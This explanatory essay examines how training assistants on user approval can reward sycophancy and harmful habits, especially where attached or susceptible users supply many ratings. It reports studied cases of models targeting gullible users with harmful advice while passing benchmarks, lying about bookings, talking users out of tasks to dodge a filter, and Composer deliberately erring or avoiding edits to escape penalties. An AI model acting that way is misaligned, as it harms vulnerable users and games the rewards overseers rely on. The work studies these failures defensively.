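In a comparison between two named products, only the user's favorite gets the bonus. With a bonus of one point, a user would choose the favorite 73% of the time even if the answers were equally good. A company that trained on these choices would reinforce whatever distinguished its product's style from its rival's, whether or not that style was better.

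### When attached users supply most of the ratings

Suppose an assistant has a charming but harmful habit of telling users that anyone who criticizes them is jealous. The charm adds 0.65 to an answer's score. Attached users subtract 0.5 for the harm, and other users subtract 1. The table shows the habit's average effect on the score when attached users supply 60% or 80% of the ratings.

| | 60% from attached users | 80% from attached users |
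|---|---|---|
| Charm | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Harm, as attached users count it | 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40 |
| Harm, as other users count it | 0.4 × −1 = −0.40 | 0.2 × −1 = −0.20 |
| Total effect on the score | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Training discourages the habit when attached users supply less than 70% of the ratings and rewards it when they supply more. Their share can cross that threshold without any change in users' opinions or in the number of attached users. If attached users make up 60% of the population, they supply 60% of the ratings when everyone rates equally often, but 80% when they rate about 2.7 times as often as everyone else.

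These numbers are invented, and most assistants probably have too few attached users to reach the tipping point this way. If 8% of users were attached, each would have to rate about 27 times as often as other users to supply 70% of the ratings. A companionship app could reach the tipping point much more easily.

The averages in the table are also an approximation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when users differ in ways that aren't in the reward model's input, the Bradley–Terry model combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each answer by its average chance of being chosen over the others. In the example, people would choose an answer with the habit over an otherwise equal answer without it 48.8% of the time in the first case and 51.3% in the second, so the conclusion is the same.

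An answer with a certain habit can be chosen more often even when the habit's average effect is negative, if a few people object strongly. Suppose the habit adds half a point for 90% of users and subtracts six points for the other 10%, whom it badly harms. The average effect is −0.15, but people would still choose the answer with the habit about 56% of the time, because the vote of someone badly harmed counts the same as the vote of someone mildly pleased.

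Even a tiny advantage in score can have a large effect on behavior. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version of training in which, if two kinds of answer are otherwise equal, the odds of seeing one of them change like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × advantage in score)

Here *β* is how strongly training favors high scores. If the jealousy habit appears in 10% of answers and has an advantage of 0.05, training raises that share to about 15% when *β* is 10 and to 58% when *β* is 50. Real training is less exact than this.

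More data wouldn't solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about paid raters who work under stress. More data averages out the effects of stress if they are random, but if stress shifts many raters' choices in the same direction, the shift remains and enters the reward. The paper presents no data showing that stress has this shared effect, but the same reasoning applies to attached users, whose excuses for the assistant would all shift their approval in the same direction.

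### Do people's biases reach real reward models?

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the other questions, it made the chosen reply more truthful. Training on a reward model therefore strengthens whichever tendency already scores higher.

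Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did not clearly change the share that took over the user's judgment. One might have expected the reward model to favor such replies, because Claude users had rated conversations of this kind above average.

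This suggests that a company can keep some of its users' biases out of its reward model, though the prompts were artificial and the reward model was only neutral, steering Claude neither toward the behavior nor away from it.

### Targeting the users who will approve

Training can favor a habit that raises ratings only among attached users, even if they supply few of the ratings, as long as the assistant can behave differently with them. In the jealousy example, the habit raises ratings by 0.15 points among attached users and lowers them by 0.35 among others. An assistant that used the habit only with attached users would get the gain without the loss.

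Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce this pattern. They used a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated conversations from 1 to 10, and the researchers retrained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid responses like those in the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

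The false booking confirmations came from one of their settings. In another, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to do something harmful. Background notes described these few as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the trained model encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

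The model learned to treat susceptible users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. When the notes and opening messages gave no clue, the model's behavior came to depend on how users replied. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

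Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the worse behavior. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Average approval wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the other 98% were getting good advice and the susceptible 2% were pleased with theirs.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behavior very little but improved scores on the public tests, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

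In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter had more trouble detecting this as harmful.

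These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful behavior, but they don't measure how many real users would. The susceptible simulated users welcomed the harm because the researchers had set them up that way, whereas the attached users in the jealousy example dislike the harm but partly excuse it. Harmful behavior might win an assistant less approval from users who merely excuse it.

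### Training on real users

Williams and colleagues did not use real users, partly because testing harmful behavior on them would have been costly and ethically difficult. Companies have since published results from training on real feedback, and Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest to an attachment problem. Han and colleagues report that hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Attached users are probably more common in these conversations, so their preferences may have had an outsized influence, but Meta did not measure attachment.

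Meta's reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Removing such examples from the data barely helped, so the company relied on a separate safety score to offset this. Average safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The effects depend on how much weight a company gives to approval. When Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1, its chatbot got 9.7% more of them and scored about 4% lower on helpfulness. The chatbot repeated goodbyes at a weight of 0.3, but not at 0.1.

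Training on feedback can work well when users soon discover mistakes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained a model on whether programmers accepted the code it suggested. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and, after automated tests, releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.1% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

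Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits.

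Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is plausible for programmers whose code won't run, but the safeguard is much weaker when users are fond of the assistant or when a wrong answer causes no visible problem.

Researchers outside these companies have had mixed results with feedback from real conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat and used them to train reward models without side-by-side choices. These models matched or beat conventional ones, and feedback from more users improved them.

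These studies make training on users' reactions look more practical than it did when Williams and colleagues wrote. They don't test whether such training makes an assistant treat attached users worse than other users. To find out, a company would have to compare how the assistant behaves toward each group before and after training.

### Could training and attachment reinforce each other?

Training on approval might make an assistant more lovable, and users who grew attached to it might then excuse more misbehavior when they rated it. If the company trained the next version on those ratings, the cycle would continue. The table shows how much evidence there is for each step.

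| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on approval makes the assistant warmer or more agreeable | Good. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful after training on hearts, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic after the April 2025 update. |
| A warmer or more agreeable assistant increases attachment | Some. Attachment grew faster with the relationship-seeking AI in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. |
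| Attachment makes users subtract less for misbehavior | None directly. This step is inferred from voters and customers. |
| Attached users supply more of the ratings | Little. This step is mostly inferred. |
| The company trains the next version on the new ratings | Good. Meta and Cursor have both trained on feedback from real users. |

An assistant's agreement, as well as its warmth, may strengthen users' attachment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which participants who talked to a neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. Among participants who talked to a sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points. Feeling understood could be a step toward attachment, though the two are not the same.

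The weakest step in this argument is the claim that attached users rate an assistant more leniently. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that emotionally dependent users may struggle to see when a chatbot's answers deserve skepticism, particularly if they are also mentally unwell, but it does not measure this risk.

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. All but one used language models. After a model failed them, users typically found a way to guard against the problem, such as checking its answers, and then a reason to keep using it. Many felt they had to use the tools to keep up with their colleagues, so they could come back without being satisfied with a model or attached to it, even if their behavior resembled excusing its faults.

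Some evidence suggests the opposite. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging as they grew attached to it, and committed customers were the harshest critics of severe product recalls. If attached users became more critical over time, their ratings would slow the cycle.

Attached users' share of the ratings could rise if critics leave or use the assistant only for practical tasks, as some of the people Noshin and colleagues describe do. The critics who stay would then no longer rate the conversations in which sycophancy does the most harm. Nobody has measured how common this is.

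The cycle could also run in reverse. In the jealousy example, training rewards the habit only if attached users supply more than 70% of the ratings. Below that level, training makes the habit rarer. If the habit was what made users attached, fewer users would then be attached, and the habit would get even less approval. Above 70%, each round of training would make both the habit and attachment more common.

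The tipping point would fall if attached users became more forgiving. If they subtracted 0.4 for the harm instead of 0.5, training would reward the habit once they supplied more than about 58% of the ratings. A 60% share, at which training previously discouraged the habit, would now be enough. A harmful habit could therefore start to spread without any change in who was rating.

### Changing how much each rating counts

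A company can limit the influence of frequent raters by giving each person the same total weight. If someone left 20 ratings, each would count for a twentieth. In the jealousy example, this would reduce attached users' influence from 80% to 60%, their share of the population, and training would discourage the habit again.

Weighting by person doesn't help if most users are attached or if the people who object have already left. It also gives more influence to people who rate only once, perhaps when they are angry, and to anyone who creates fake accounts. And it wouldn't have protected the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the harm didn't depend on one group's ratings outnumbering another's.

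*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses more elaborate weights, adjusting the weight of preference data when training reward models for particular targets. If a company chose high ratings from its current users as the target, the weights could favor the most forgiving people.

Another approach is to model the differences between raters. One formula in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives each person their own sensitivity, *γ*:

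P(this person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(s_A − s_B))

The scores *s* are the same for everyone. People with a high *γ* nearly always choose the answer with the higher score, while those with a low *γ* choose almost at random. The formula therefore reduces the influence of careless raters, but not necessarily of loyal ones. Someone who excuses the same fault every time is consistent, and if most raters do so, the people who object may get a low *γ*, as if they were unreliable.

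To correct for loyalty, a company would need to estimate how much each group of raters lowers its ratings for misbehavior. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that side-by-side choices alone can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires people to rank at least three answers. The company could avoid this problem by measuring attachment separately and labeling the groups in advance.

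It could then train one reward model on attached users' choices and another on everyone else's, and have both score the same answers with known faults. In the jealousy example, the attached users' model would subtract 0.5 for the harm and the other would subtract 1. If the two groups had judged similar conversations, that difference would be some of the missing evidence that attachment softens ratings. It wouldn't show which penalty was right, and neither reward model would penalize a fault that both groups had missed.

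*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A range would show that some users liked an answer while others objected, even when the average was a harmless-looking +0.05. The company could have people review such answers before training on them.

### Should rules or experts overrule users?

A company can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the assistant more sycophantic. If a habit has an unwanted reward advantage of 0.05, and answers with and without it otherwise score the same, the penalty is 0.05.

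Penalizing agreement requires a reliable way to detect it, but agreement can be subtle. An assistant might never say that a false belief is true but mention only the facts that support it. Training could also teach the assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty mathematically but have not tested it in full training. Earlier research did find that a simpler version reduced sycophancy.

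The researchers think their results support training on written principles or on the judgments of other AI models, which don't depend on whether a user enjoyed an answer. Expert reviewers with no attachment to the assistant offer a similar advantage.

The objection is that these methods replace users' judgment with the company's. Han and colleagues turned to real users partly because expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Someone who wants a warm companion, and understands what it is, could reasonably resent a company for training it to be less warm because reviewers found the warmth unhealthy. A company might also write principles that suit its own interests.

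Users also know things that reviewers don't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, researchers planted errors in answers to difficult questions and had models revise the answers with or without simulated user feedback. They then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. When a stronger model wrote the revisions, an AI judge preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time. A company that relied on such a judge could train its assistant to ignore valid complaints.

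But training on users' choices isn't neutral either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making a collective decision. The company already decides whose ratings to collect, how often to ask and how much each answer counts. If it publishes its principles, users can at least dispute them, which is harder with a reward model.

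Users' judgment should carry the most weight on matters that they can see and that mainly affect them, such as whether code ran or an answer was too long. It should carry less weight when the harm is hidden or falls on someone else. For example, users can't give informed approval to a promotion they don't know about, and they shouldn't be able to approve a cruel message on behalf of the person who will receive it.

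A company could give an assistant points for approval only when its behavior is acceptable. If the company instead adds the scores for approval and behavior together, a somewhat harmful answer can still score well if it is charming enough. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, and a company could set a similar minimum for honesty or safety. Charm would then affect only the choice between acceptable answers.

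Such a minimum would still depend on the company's ability to recognize bad behavior. Williams and colleagues' filter worked in much the same way, and the model learned to discourage bookings instead of lying about them. Composer similarly began asking questions to avoid making edits that might score badly. In both cases, people discovered the new problem by examining the model's behavior, since it was not visible in the rewards.
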